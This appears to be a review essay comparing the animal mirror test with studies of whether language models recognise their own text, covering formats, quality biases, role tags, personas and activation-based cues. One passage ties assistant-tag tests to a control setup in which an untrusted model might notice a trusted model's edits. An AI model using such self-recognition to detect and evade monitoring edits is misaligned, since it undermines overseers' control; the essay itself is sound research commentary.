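The analogy between animals and models is weakest for the body. A chimpanzee's face stays attached to the chimpanzee, which can feel and move it. A model has no such continuous body, and the text it has written is more like the dog's urine, something it produced and no longer controls. The model's policy is a better candidate for a self, but a page of text is only a small sample of what the policy can produce.

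It is also unclear what a mirror would add. A chimpanzee needs one to see its own brow, but a chat model's input already includes everything it has written in the conversation, so sending that text back would give it no new information about itself.

Marking the text directly is easier, because an experimenter can put words the model didn't write under the assistant tag. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can distinguish such words from ones they intended, apparently by checking them against their activations, the intermediate numbers they compute while processing text. If so, this is closer to feeling a mark on the skin than to seeing it in a mirror, and animal researchers use sham marks to rule out detection by touch.

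In a new conversation the model no longer has that cue. *A mirror test for LLMs* compares models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form long-term memories and relies on notes to himself. Gallup's chimpanzees could remember their ten days with the mirror. A model's nearest equivalent to those ten days may be post-training, when it learns from its own answers. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* reports that a small chat model could reliably tell its own outputs from human writing, but the version without post-training could not.

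A popular model also runs as many identical copies at once. Suppose a model reads a reply that another copy wrote in a different conversation. The reply is its own if "self" means the policy, but not if it means the participant in this conversation. Writing style can't show which copy wrote the reply, since both choose their words with the same probabilities. Researchers therefore have to decide which kind of self they are testing for before they can say whether an answer is right, a decision they never have to make with a chimpanzee.

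Finally, language models are trained on many descriptions of the mirror test and how animals pass it, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had no way of learning what he hoped to see. A model can write "I recognize myself" because those words usually follow in such descriptions, so the statement is weaker evidence of self-recognition than an untrained chimpanzee touching the mark. Leaving mirrors out of the prompt reduces this problem, but even asking "did you write this?" suggests that the answer might be yes.

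### Showing a chatbot its own conversation

The simplest adaptations of the mirror test are informal. In one, a user sends a chatbot a screenshot of their chat, answers each reply with a new screenshot, and waits for the chatbot to remark that the pictures show their conversation. The online post *ChatGPT can learn indirect control* describes a harder version in which the user challenged ChatGPT to make the pictures contain certain words, without telling it that they were screenshots. After three pictures, ChatGPT worked out that it only had to write the words in its reply.

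Unlike a finished page of text, each picture in these demonstrations depends on what the chatbot has just written, much as a reflection depends on how an animal has just moved. The chatbot could use that dependence to work out where the pictures come from.

But readers who repeated the test disagreed about what ChatGPT was responding to. One commenter on *ChatGPT can learn indirect control* reported that the test seemed to work only if the screenshot included the label "ChatGPT" beside the reply, in which case the chatbot may have recognized its name. Another got the same result by pasting the message without any name. A third tried screenshots from a parallel conversation, which ChatGPT seemed to misinterpret.

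Pasting the reply back removes the label but makes the task much easier. The original reply is still in the model's input, so the model only has to compare two pieces of text to notice the match. A short program could do the same and print "that's what I just wrote". The model is more impressive because nobody wrote it for this purpose, but it has only shown that it can notice repetition.

The demonstrations also leave out the mark. The dye gave the chimpanzees something to discover about their own bodies that they could learn only from the mirror. A chatbot can say what it recognizes, which a chimpanzee can't, but no statement can replace that discovery. Changing a sentence before pasting the reply back wouldn't help much if the original stayed in the conversation, because the model could compare the two versions. The experimenter has to remove the original so that the model must judge from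 the text alone.

### Fifty answers from five chatbots

In *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025) asked Perplexity, Claude, ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Copilot ten questions, such as whether each would prefer to be conscious. They then pooled the 50 answers and asked each system to identify its own in a separate chat that didn't contain the original exchange. They report accuracy of 100% for Claude, Gemini and Copilot, 50% for ChatGPT-4 and 25% for Perplexity.

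The researchers kept each system's ten answers together, so a system had to choose among five sets, not 50 separate answers. Perplexity put its own set fourth and scored 25%, so the score appears to be one divided by the number of guesses needed. A system that ranked the sets at random would average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 46%. ChatGPT-4 therefore scored close to chance, and Perplexity scored below chance.

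The study effectively has five results, one per system, and three systems chose correctly on the first attempt. If all five had been guessing with a one-in-five chance of being right, three or more would have chosen correctly about 6% of the time. The systems also scored the answers one by one, but these scores add little evidence. Gemini gave all ten of its own answers a 10 and all ten of Copilot's a 6, as if it had first decided which system wrote each set.

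Gemini and Copilot, two of the three systems that succeeded, may have recognized their answers by the names in them, unless the researchers removed those names before the second stage. In the printed answers, Gemini says that Google created it, and Copilot gives both its own name and Microsoft's. Claude's printed answers don't name Claude or its maker. Perplexity mistakenly picked ChatGPT-4's set as most like its own, partly for "its view on consciousness", although Perplexity had written that it would prefer to be conscious and ChatGPT-4 that it would prefer not to be.

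The design keeps two useful features of animal experiments: a subject that has to tell itself from others, and foils for it to reject. It has no mark in Gallup's sense, because Alavi and colleagues told the systems beforehand to write answers they would recognize later, in effect asking them to mark themselves. The design also doesn't control for the quality heuristic. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had models write questions to identify their own answers, and the models tended to pick whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who wrote it.

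Alavi and colleagues acknowledge that a system may just be matching word patterns, and they do not claim that success shows human-like self-awareness. They treat success as one possible threshold for what they call life-like systems. Five choices with possible name leaks are too little evidence even for that threshold.

### A story with a foreign passage

*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, comes closer to the original test because it uses a real mark. One model writes a story, a second model (which can be the same as the first) rewrites part of it, and the first model has to say which part has changed. Across six models and 36,000 stories, the models that wrote the stories located the change more often than chance.

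Accuracy varied widely between pairs of models, and model A could be good at spotting B's changes while B was worse at spotting A's. Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, perhaps partly because a longer story has more wrong places to choose from. Changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

An experiment this large can also detect an above-chance result that is too weak to matter much. If the stories were spread evenly over all 36 pairings of writer and editor, each pairing would have 1,000. If a model then had to choose among ten passages, guessing would give 10%, and an accuracy of 12% over 1,000 stories would already be statistically significant.

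More importantly, a model could find the change without recognizing anything as its own. A good editor can often tell where a second author has taken over a novel, even without knowing either author's work. To separate this skill from self-recognition, you would need to vary both who wrote the story and who changed it, as the magpie experiment varied both the mirror and the color of the sticker. The table lists the cues available in each case.

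| | The model's own story | Another model's story |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage rewritten by a different model** | awkward joins, a change of style, *a mismatch with the model's own habits* | awkward joins, a change of style |
| **Passage rewritten by the story's author (sham mark)** | awkward joins | awkward joins, *a match with the author's habits, if the model knows them* |

If a model recognizes its own writing, it should find a foreign rewrite more easily in its own stories than in other models' stories. If it finds the change equally well in both, it is probably just good at detecting changes in text. Even a clear advantage in its own stories could come from familiarity with the style, as with the gartersnakes, rather than recognition that the style is its own.

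Zhu and colleagues also remove the surprise, because their question reveals that there is a change to find. A closer match would be to ask a model to polish its own story, without telling it about the foreign passage, and count how often it rewrites that passage. The baseline would be how often it rewrites the original passage when it is left in place.

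## Can language models pick out text they wrote?

Most studies of own-text recognition ask a model whether it wrote a given text, without any equivalent of the mirror or the mark. The answers should be easier to score than a chimpanzee's movements because the researcher knows who wrote each text. Yet results range from reliable recognition to none. Much of the disagreement comes from which other texts researchers use for comparison and how they ask the question.

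### Conflicting results

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan et al., 2026) summarizes the early work. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that OpenAI's GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from text by people. Laine and colleagues found that several models could do this better than chance when shown the two texts side by side. But when Davidson and colleagues tested models on telling their own answers from other models' answers, they found that the models mostly used the quality heuristic.

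The task is easier when a human wrote the comparison text. A model that knows it is an AI and can tell AI text from human text can pass without knowing anything about its own style. Those abilities don't help when another chatbot wrote the comparison text.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) used only AI-written texts in *Know Thyself?*. Ten models from eight companies each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts and answered two questions about each: whether it had written the text, and which of the ten models had.

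When asked to name the author, the models were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. On the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, though those families had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right only about its own texts. Six of the ten models never named themselves. In their written reasoning, models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude, as if they were guessing which author was most prestigious.

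Some of the errors had little to do with style. GPT-5, one of the ten candidates, reasoned that OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5 yet, so it couldn't be real. A model that rules itself out this way won't name itself, even if the text seems familiar.

### What counts as a good score

On the yes-or-no question, the ten models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%.

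Suppose a model reads 100 texts, ten of which it wrote. If it always answers "not mine", it is right about the other 90 and scores 90% accuracy. We can avoid rewarding this by weighting the two classes equally. The model then scores 50%, the average of 0% on its own texts and 100% on the others. A model that always answers "mine" also scores 50%. St. Amand and colleagues use the term "attribution bias" for this tendency to give the same answer regardless of who wrote the text.

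Bai and colleagues treat any score below their 90% baseline as a failure, which is too strict. Suppose a model claims 60% of its own texts and 30% of the foils. It has some ability to tell them apart, and it scores 65% when its own texts and the foils count equally. Yet its raw accuracy is 69%, far below the baseline. Its F1, which combines the share of its own texts that it claims with the share of its claims that are correct, is 28%. Bai and colleagues found that every model had an F1 below 30%, so their yes-or-no results don't rule out a modest ability to recognize one's own text.

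Caution can also lower a model's score. GPT-5 rarely claimed any text as its own, and in one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. Its failure to claim a text is as hard to interpret as a child's failure to touch the mark in the mirror test.

Showing texts in pairs prevents a model from rejecting everything, but it lets the quality heuristic influence the answers more. If a model can't recognize its own writing and always picks the better text as its own, it scores 70% when its text is better than the foil's in 70% of pairs, and 30% when its text is better in only 30% of them. A researcher who happened to choose weak foils would conclude that the model recognizes itself, and one who chose strong foils would conclude that it mistakes other models' work for its own.

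### The same texts in four formats

St. Amand and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by giving the same texts to the same models in different formats. They used 21 models from seven companies, most released in 2024 or 2025. The models responded to 250 prompts from four domains: summaries of how-to articles, ordinary chatbot requests, sensitive questions (such as how to fake a bank statement) and programming problems.

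In the pairwise format, the researchers showed a model its own response beside another model's and asked it to choose its own. They showed each pair twice with the order reversed, so a model that always chose the first response would score 50%. In the individual format, they showed a model one response and asked whether the model had written it. They told the model that half the responses were its own, and when scoring they gave equal weight to responses it had written and responses it hadn't.

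They also varied the role tags. With user tags, they put the responses in the user's message and told the model that it had written one of them in another conversation. With assistant tags, they presented the responses as the model's own earlier turns and told it that someone had, or might have, replaced one with another model's text. The assistant-tag format resembles a safety measure in which a trusted model edits an untrusted model's output. The untrusted model might notice the edit.

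Typical scores were higher when texts were presented in pairs than individually, and higher with user tags than with assistant tags. Scores varied widely between models. In pairs with user tags, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80% or more in all four domains, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below chance in several domains.

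In the individual format, most models scored much closer to 50% than in the paired format. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to eighth, and Qwen 3.0 80B from third to twelfth. GPT-4.1 was an exception and did well in both formats and every domain. Pairs may help because they give a model about twice as much text and let it compare the two styles directly.

The domain mattered too, but in no consistent way. Models that reasoned before answering mostly did best on the sensitive questions. Claude Opus 4.1 did noticeably worse on code when it reasoned first. GPT-OSS 120B did much better on sensitive questions individually than in pairs, which St. Amand and colleagues attribute to its refusing most of them. If a model can predict that it would usually refuse, it can easily identify a refusal as its own.

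### Own text or better text?

To measure quality, St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, voters should prefer its answer with this probability:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 100-point lead should win 64% of votes, and the 70% in the example above corresponds to a lead of about 147 points.

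In all four formats, models recognized their own text more accurately the higher they were rated above the foil's author. In pairs with user tags, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points for every 100 rating points. A model that always claimed the answer voters preferred would show a similar rise of about 14 percentage points, because that is how much a 100-point lead raises its chance of winning a vote. Models scored almost perfectly against much weaker authors and below 50% against stronger ones.

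The researchers also asked 18 of the models which response was better, using almost the same wording as the recognition question. The models that most often preferred their own response were also the most accurate at recognizing it. The R², the share of variation in recognition accuracy that this preference could account for, was 0.61 to 0.89 in pairs, depending on the domain, and 0.04 to 0.75 in the individual format. Scores in the individual format were bunched near 50%, which weakens any correlation.

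This correlation could arise because models prefer text they recognize as their own, or because they claim text that seems good. The second must happen at least some of the time, because accuracy falls below chance against stronger authors. A model that recognized its own text and favored it would not keep picking the stronger author's text as its own.

To estimate how accurately each model picks out its own text when quality is equal, St. Amand and colleagues fitted a line to the results and read off the model's accuracy against an author with the same rating. The table counts a model twice if they tested it both with and without reasoning.

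| Format | Average accuracy at equal ratings | Above 50% | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, user tags | 59.9% | 21 of 23 | Qwen 3.0 80B, 78.4% |
| Individual, user tags | 54.0% | 19 of 23 | Claude Opus 4.1, 61.5% |
| Pairs, assistant tags | 59.8% | 12 of 12 | Claude Opus 4.1, 79.2% |
| Individual, assistant tags | 51.6% | 8 of 12 | Claude Opus 4.1, 54.4% |

Most models still do better than chance, but the typical advantage is small. In pairs with user tags, the average of 59.9% would fall to 50% if the other author were rated about 66 points higher, so a moderately better writer is enough to cancel a typical model's advantage in recognizing its own text.

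The format also matters more for some models than the averages suggest. With equal ratings and user tags, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% in pairs and 51% individually. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54% in pairs with user tags and 69% with assistant tags. The 12 models that took both pairwise tests averaged 58% with user tags and 60% with assistant tags, so the tags made little difference overall once the ratings were equal.

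Arena ratings are an imperfect way to match quality. Two models with the same overall rating may differ considerably at programming, for example. A more basic problem is that a model's preferences may differ from the voters'. Post-training shapes both how a model writes and which writing it prefers, so it could rate its own response above one that voters like equally, and identify it as its own for that reason. It would then score above 50% at equal ratings without recognizing its own writing. A better test would use only pairs in which the model rates the other response higher. If it still identifies its own response, it can't be doing so by picking the one it rates higher.

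St. Amand and colleagues also looked only at pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other, where the stronger model should win at most 53% of votes. Across all pairs, capability and recognition had correlations of 0.58 to 0.80, depending on the domain, but among the closely matched pairs the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.27. Some models, including Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed above chance. The researchers treat the result as preliminary because few pairs were this closely matched, and many of those came from the same company.

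They did not control for length or correctness either. Length probably matters, since in earlier work by Ackerman and Panickssery, a small Llama model got worse at recognizing its own text when the texts were equally long.

### Training models to claim text

Even if recognition is weak by default, it may be easy to teach. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models on examples labeled as their own or another model's, using one format at a time, then tested them in formats they had not been trained on. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on ordinary chatbot requests.

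| Unpracticed format | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, user tags | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| Individual, user tags | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Pairs, assistant tags | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| Individual, assistant tags | +4 | 0 | +13 |

St. Amand and colleagues conclude that the training transfers broadly. It did in Qwen, but Llama improved only modestly and GPT-OSS barely changed. Three models are too few to tell which result is typical.

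Transfer between domains was about as large on average but less consistent. After training on pairs from other domains, Llama gained 54 points on the sensitive questions, while Qwen lost 28 points on them and 17 on summaries. All three models gained at least 15 points on chatbot requests. Code was the hardest domain to transfer to. Qwen gained 33 points on it, Llama did not change, and GPT-OSS lost 11.

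The researchers then trained two of the models to claim another model's text as their own, and this transferred as well. Qwen learned to claim GPT-OSS 120B's text from ordinary chatbot requests alone, and the rate at which it did so on the sensitive questions rose by 95 percentage points. The task may have been easy, because GPT-OSS 120B refuses most of those questions, which makes its responses stand out.

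This experiment makes it hard to treat trained recognition as self-knowledge. The training teaches a model to answer "mine" to text in a particular style, and it works whether or not the label is true. It can also change which answers the model favors as a judge, and that preference also depends on the label rather than on who wrote the text. The trained pigeons are a reasonable comparison because their behavior is real and extends to new situations, but their trainers chose what they would respond to.

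### What "you" refers to

A model asked "did you write this?" might also rely on the role tag. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by placing the same message under an assistant, user or system tag and asking 25 models who had written it. All 25 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The model being tested didn't need to have written the message.

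Only seven of the 25 models could tell that the assistant message was their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the message had an assistant tag, and at most 0.07 when it had another tag. Most of the seven could do this only after reasoning. Li and colleagues also ran a more natural version, in which the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation. Five of 17 models succeeded in that version.

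These models were following the record of the conversation, which is usually sensible. But following the record is a different ability from recognizing a style, and it would lead a model to claim a forged message as its own. St. Amand and colleagues' assistant-tag format prevents this shortcut, because every response has the same tag and the question includes a warning that the tag may be wrong. To measure both abilities in one experiment, researchers could put a model's own text and a foil under each kind of tag.

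Even without misleading tags, it can be unclear which text should count as the model's own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether one-sentence summaries of news articles were its own. The model gave a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries and near zero for text written by people. This is strong performance for such short texts, although each condition had only about 30 summaries.

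But the model was similarly confident that it had written summaries by its base model, the version before post-training. This is an error only if we count the two versions as different authors. G. suggests that the model was recognizing text it *could* have produced. A model with no memory of writing the text may not be able to do much better.

G. also had the model write in character. The ordinary assistant later claimed the text as its own with a probability of 0.89 when the character was a librarian and 0.05 when it was a pirate. The same parameters had produced both texts, but the model was unlikely to claim the pirate text because it didn't sound like the assistant.

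The model's answers also changed when it judged in character. G. tried 22 characters as both writers and judges, and the average character claimed its own text with a probability of 0.78. Each character's text got its highest probability when the model judged it as that character, so "you" seems to refer to whichever character the model is playing. But some characters also claimed much that they hadn't written. The pirate, for example, claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30.

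### How well do current models do?

The most recent benchmark to include own-text recognition mostly covers models that are now old. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) tested 18 models released in 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model continued a short text, and the researchers paired its continuation with the original human one. They labeled the two writers "entity 1" and "entity 2" and asked the model which entity it was. In a second version, they showed the model a new pair and asked which entity had written each text.

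The second version doesn't require self-recognition, because any careful reader could match two texts by the same author. Guessing would give 50% on both versions. Across most of the benchmark's 15 kinds of task, the average model scored 22% to 46% of the way from chance to a perfect score. If own-text recognition was typical of these tasks, average accuracy on it was about 61% to 73%.

Tests that ask a model to tell its own text from human text are also becoming too easy to be useful. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. A model this good at spotting AI writing could pass these tests just by knowing that it is an AI.

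No scores appear to be available yet that directly measure how well the strongest current models pick out their own text. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Desai and colleagues, who showed a model one text and asked which AI had written it, without listing candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs.

| Model guessing | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts from eight other labs | Right exact model, all texts |
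|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The three best models can clearly distinguish the styles of the largest labs, which the models Bai and colleagues tested a year earlier could not do. The quality heuristic doesn't explain this, because a Claude model that credited all good writing to Anthropic would get the texts from OpenAI and Google wrong, and these models rarely make that mistake.

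Naming the exact model is much harder, and success depends mainly on how long that model has been public. Opus 5.5 named the right model for about half the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 named the right model for one of 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. Both usually named an older model from the same lab instead.

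The same problem probably prevents a model from naming itself. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the 34 authors and wrote 75 of the roughly 2,550 texts. It named the exact model correctly for only 0.1% of all texts, so it named itself correctly at most about three times. Its own style may still have been familiar to it. A new model has usually seen little or nothing about itself in training, so it may recognize its family's style but attribute the text to an older model in that family. A model asked "was it you?" might do better because it can answer without having learned its own name.

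A model might also claim texts it didn't write. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon all attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly named the developer for 93% of texts by an earlier Kimi, so it wasn't simply unfamiliar with the company. Desai and colleagues note that the errors fit Anthropic's reports that the developers of both models had trained on Claude's outputs. If so, the two models imitate Claude well enough that a Claude model asked about one of these texts might well claim to have written it.

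## What cues do models use to tell their own text from others'?

If a Claude model claimed an imitator's text as its own, it would probably be responding to style. Models also have other cues. A model calculates a probability for every token it reads, so it could claim whichever text it finds most predictable. Within a conversation, it could compare a reply with what it had been about to write, or go by the role tag. Researchers have tested each of these cues, partly by examining the numbers inside the model.

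### Predictable text

A model's surprise at a token, measured in nats, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model had given that token. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats. Models mostly write tokens they give a high probability, but a model's surprise isn't always lower on its own text than on text by others.

Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two words, and picks the first 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. When it reads the first word its surprise is 0.36 nats, and when it reads the second its surprise is 1.20. Its average surprise at its own text is therefore

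0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61

If a foil always picks the first word, the model's average surprise at the foil's text is only 0.36. The foil's text then looks more familiar to the model than the model's own text does, although the model would almost never write a long run of first words.

More generally, when a model with policy *p* reads text by an author with policy *q*, its average surprise is

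−Σ *q*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*) = H(*q*) + D(*q* ‖ *p*)

The entropy of the author's policy, H(*q*), measures how unpredictable the author is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(*q* ‖ *p*), measures how far the author's habits are from the model's. When a model reads its own text, D is zero but H usually isn't, so a sufficiently predictable foil can have a lower sum of the two even if its habits are different.

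To use likelihood properly, the model has to compare its own policy with another author's. If the model chooses the first word with probability 0.7 and the other author always chooses it, ten first words in a row have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, under the model's policy and 1 under the other author's. They therefore favor the other author by about 35 to 1, while a single second word would rule that author out. This comparison requires the model to know something about how other authors write, as well as how it writes itself.

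Famous passages are a real example of text that is familiar to a model but written by someone else. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct predicted the next words of well-known texts, such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, with high confidence, but still gave a probability near zero that it had written them.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, measured how well a model's surprise at a text distinguishes its own writing from a human's. They had four small models summarize 8,192 BBC news articles in a sentence or two, and compared these summaries with the BBC's own. The table's first two columns show how often a randomly chosen summary by the model was less surprising to it than a randomly chosen human one, so 50% is chance. The last column gives the equivalent score for a classifier they trained on the models' activations, the intermediate numbers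 a model computes as it reads.

| Model | Surprise, with the prompt | Surprise, without the prompt | Classifier, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7% | 32.3% | 99.99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 47.9% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.1% | 52.3% | 98.6% |

Surprise is an almost perfect cue if the model has the prompt that produced the summary, but without the prompt it is useless for the Llama models. Human summaries were less surprising to Ministral about two-thirds of the time, perhaps because some of them were in its training data.

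The classifier's success shows that the activations contain a strong signal, even for a single sentence. But all the comparison texts were written by humans, so the signal could be that an AI wrote the summary, not that this particular model did. The classifier also learned from thousands of labeled examples, so its score is weak evidence about whether the model would use the signal when asked who wrote something.

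At least one model seems not to use surprise as a cue, even when it would help. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2025), Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery showed the model pairs of texts, one its own and one by someone else, along with the instructions for writing them. In one set, the model's own text was less surprising to it than the human text in 99% of pairs. Yet across all comparisons, differences in surprise had a correlation of at most 0.16 with the model's choices, and the model usually tended to pick the more surprising text as its own. In most cases it would have scored higher by picking the less surprising one.

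### A familiar style

Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model learned its own style during post-training. They compared it with its base model on texts shown one at a time. The chat model did better than chance on three of four sets of texts, scoring 57% to 66%, and scored 52% on the fourth. The base model stayed within two points of 50% on all four.

The two versions also used length differently. Llama's texts were often longer than the human ones, and both versions responded to the difference. The chat model correctly treated greater length as a sign of its own writing, while the base model attributed the longer text to someone else. Post-training had apparently taught the chat model which kind of text was its own, not just how to detect a difference.

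A chat model's knowledge of its own writing might not be very specific. It has learned that it is an AI assistant, and it could know from its training data that assistants write at length. Once the researchers made all the texts equally long, the model could still often tell its own text from human text, but had little or no ability to tell it from other chatbots' text. You would expect this if it mainly recognized the general style of AI assistants.

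Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the cue inside the model. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly, each with one text by the model and one by a person, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two kinds of text. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers can push a model's activations along it.

When the researchers added the direction about halfway through the network as the model answered, it identified every text as its own, including a news report about election lawsuits that it otherwise attributed to a journalist. When they subtracted the direction, the model answered that it had written none of them. Adding the direction had no effect on the model's answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question about names, so it doesn't simply make the model agree. The researchers also tried applying the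 direction only to the text the model was reading, and not to its answer. Given two texts, the model then tended to choose whichever one they had altered.

The direction therefore affects whether the model answers "me". When the researchers removed it during the answer, the share of texts the model identified as its own fell from about half to less than 30%, regardless of who had written them. But when they removed it from the texts themselves, the model's confidence in the right answer fell in only 53% to 58% of trials, so most of the evidence the model uses must come from elsewhere.

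The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. Post-training encourages the first kind and discourages the second, so the direction may link text that sounds like a good assistant with text the model wrote itself. That link would also help explain why the quality heuristic is so common.

A model's activations can contain a usable signal of whether it wrote a text, even when its answers don't reflect that signal. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested three models of about 8 billion parameters in the individual format. The models' average accuracies were only 39%, 49% and 49%, although their own texts and other authors' texts produced visibly different activations. The researchers think this information is lost when the model converts its final activations into word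 probabilities.

They then raised the accuracies to 83%, 66% and 88% by editing the models' activations. They first used texts with known authors to find which patterns of activation went with the model's own writing. For each new text, their program classified the author by checking which patterns the activations matched better, then pushed the activations toward the corresponding answer. Because the model was made to give the program's answer, the new scores measure how well the program can identify the author from the activations, rather than how well the model can recognize its own writing unaided.

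A model's activations can differ between its own texts and others' even if it has no sense of which texts are its own, just as they would differ between French and English. They also differed between human and ChatGPT texts. Asking one model, Qwen3-8B, about authorship separated its own texts further from the others and made human and ChatGPT texts harder to distinguish. This finding is more relevant because the question may have led the model to sort texts into its own and everyone else's, but the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can exaggerate or hide such groupings.

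### Confidence while reading

A model's own text may also affect it when nobody asks about authorship. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured output entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. Entropy depends only on the model's prediction, unlike surprise, which also depends on the token that actually came. If a model gives one token nearly all the probability, its entropy is close to zero.

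Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Most of that gap could come from the difference between chat and web text, so G. and Lindsey had five chat models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had just been easy for any model to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on those.

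The gap between Llama's uncertainty when reading its own answers and when reading other models' answers was largest when the answers had an assistant tag, but it remained when they had a user tag or no tag. Llama's base model was about as uncertain when reading the chat model's answers as when reading other models' answers. The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

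The researchers also tracked OLMo-3 32B through post-training. After training on example answers, the model's entropy was lower on its own text only when that text appeared under the assistant tag. After a second stage of training it to prefer some answers to others, the effect appeared under every tag. Neither stage required training on the model's own outputs. This complicates Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation that a chat model recognizes its own text because it has had experience with it. However, they studied models' statements about authorship, which might depend on something else.

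Two further experiments tested whether the effect comes from the model or from the assistant character it usually plays. In the first, all five models wrote and read as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each still had its lowest entropy on its own text, so the effect doesn't depend on the usual assistant voice. In the second, Llama alone wrote and read as eight different characters. Its entropy was lower when the reader and writer were the same character, and lowest when both were the ordinary assistant. By this measure, what counts as a model's own text depends partly on which character it is playing.

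Part of the explanation seems to be that surprising tokens make a model less certain about what comes next. G. and Lindsey added one token at a time to a fixed text and found that the change in entropy roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ *a* × (S − H) / H + *β*

H is the entropy before the token, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is the model's surprise at the token. On text the model has generated normally, average surprise equals entropy, so the first term averages zero. The constant *β* was close to zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, so entropy fell there even when a token's surprise equaled the entropy before it. When the researchers altered the activations that represent surprise, entropy also changed, which suggests that surprise is a cause of the change in entropy.

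The equation also implies that low entropy is not a reliable sign of authorship. For the foil that always picks the first word, S is 0.36 and H is 0.61, so (S − H) / H is about −0.42. The model should therefore become more certain while reading this foil than while reading its own text. The experiment didn't test this, because its foils were ordinary answers by other chatbots. A model could have low entropy on its own text simply because it is a good predictor reading text that suits it.

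G. looked for a link between entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty about a text, and whether the model claims to have written it. In his experiment with 22 characters, the ordinary assistant claimed fewer of a character's summaries the more uncertain it was about them relative to the character's own uncertainty (correlation −0.81). When the judge was an unusual character, such as a dragon, its claims depended more on how certain it was compared with the ordinary assistant on the same text.

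G. interprets this as a rough version of the likelihood comparison, with the assistant as the other possible author. Such a comparison would let a character avoid claiming text merely because it's easy to predict. When he put other characters in the assistant's place, the assistant remained among the three best comparisons, out of 23, for seven of the eight most unusual judges. But the evidence is correlational, and the theory doesn't cover the most common case, in which the ordinary assistant is the judge, because comparing the assistant with itself always gives zero.

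### What the model was about to say

Within a conversation, a model can use information that isn't in the text. Before it produces each token, it calculates which tokens are likely, and those calculations remain available to it later in the conversation. It could therefore check whether a reply matches the tokens it had calculated were likely.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can tell its own words from prefills, which are words that someone else puts in its reply. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident.

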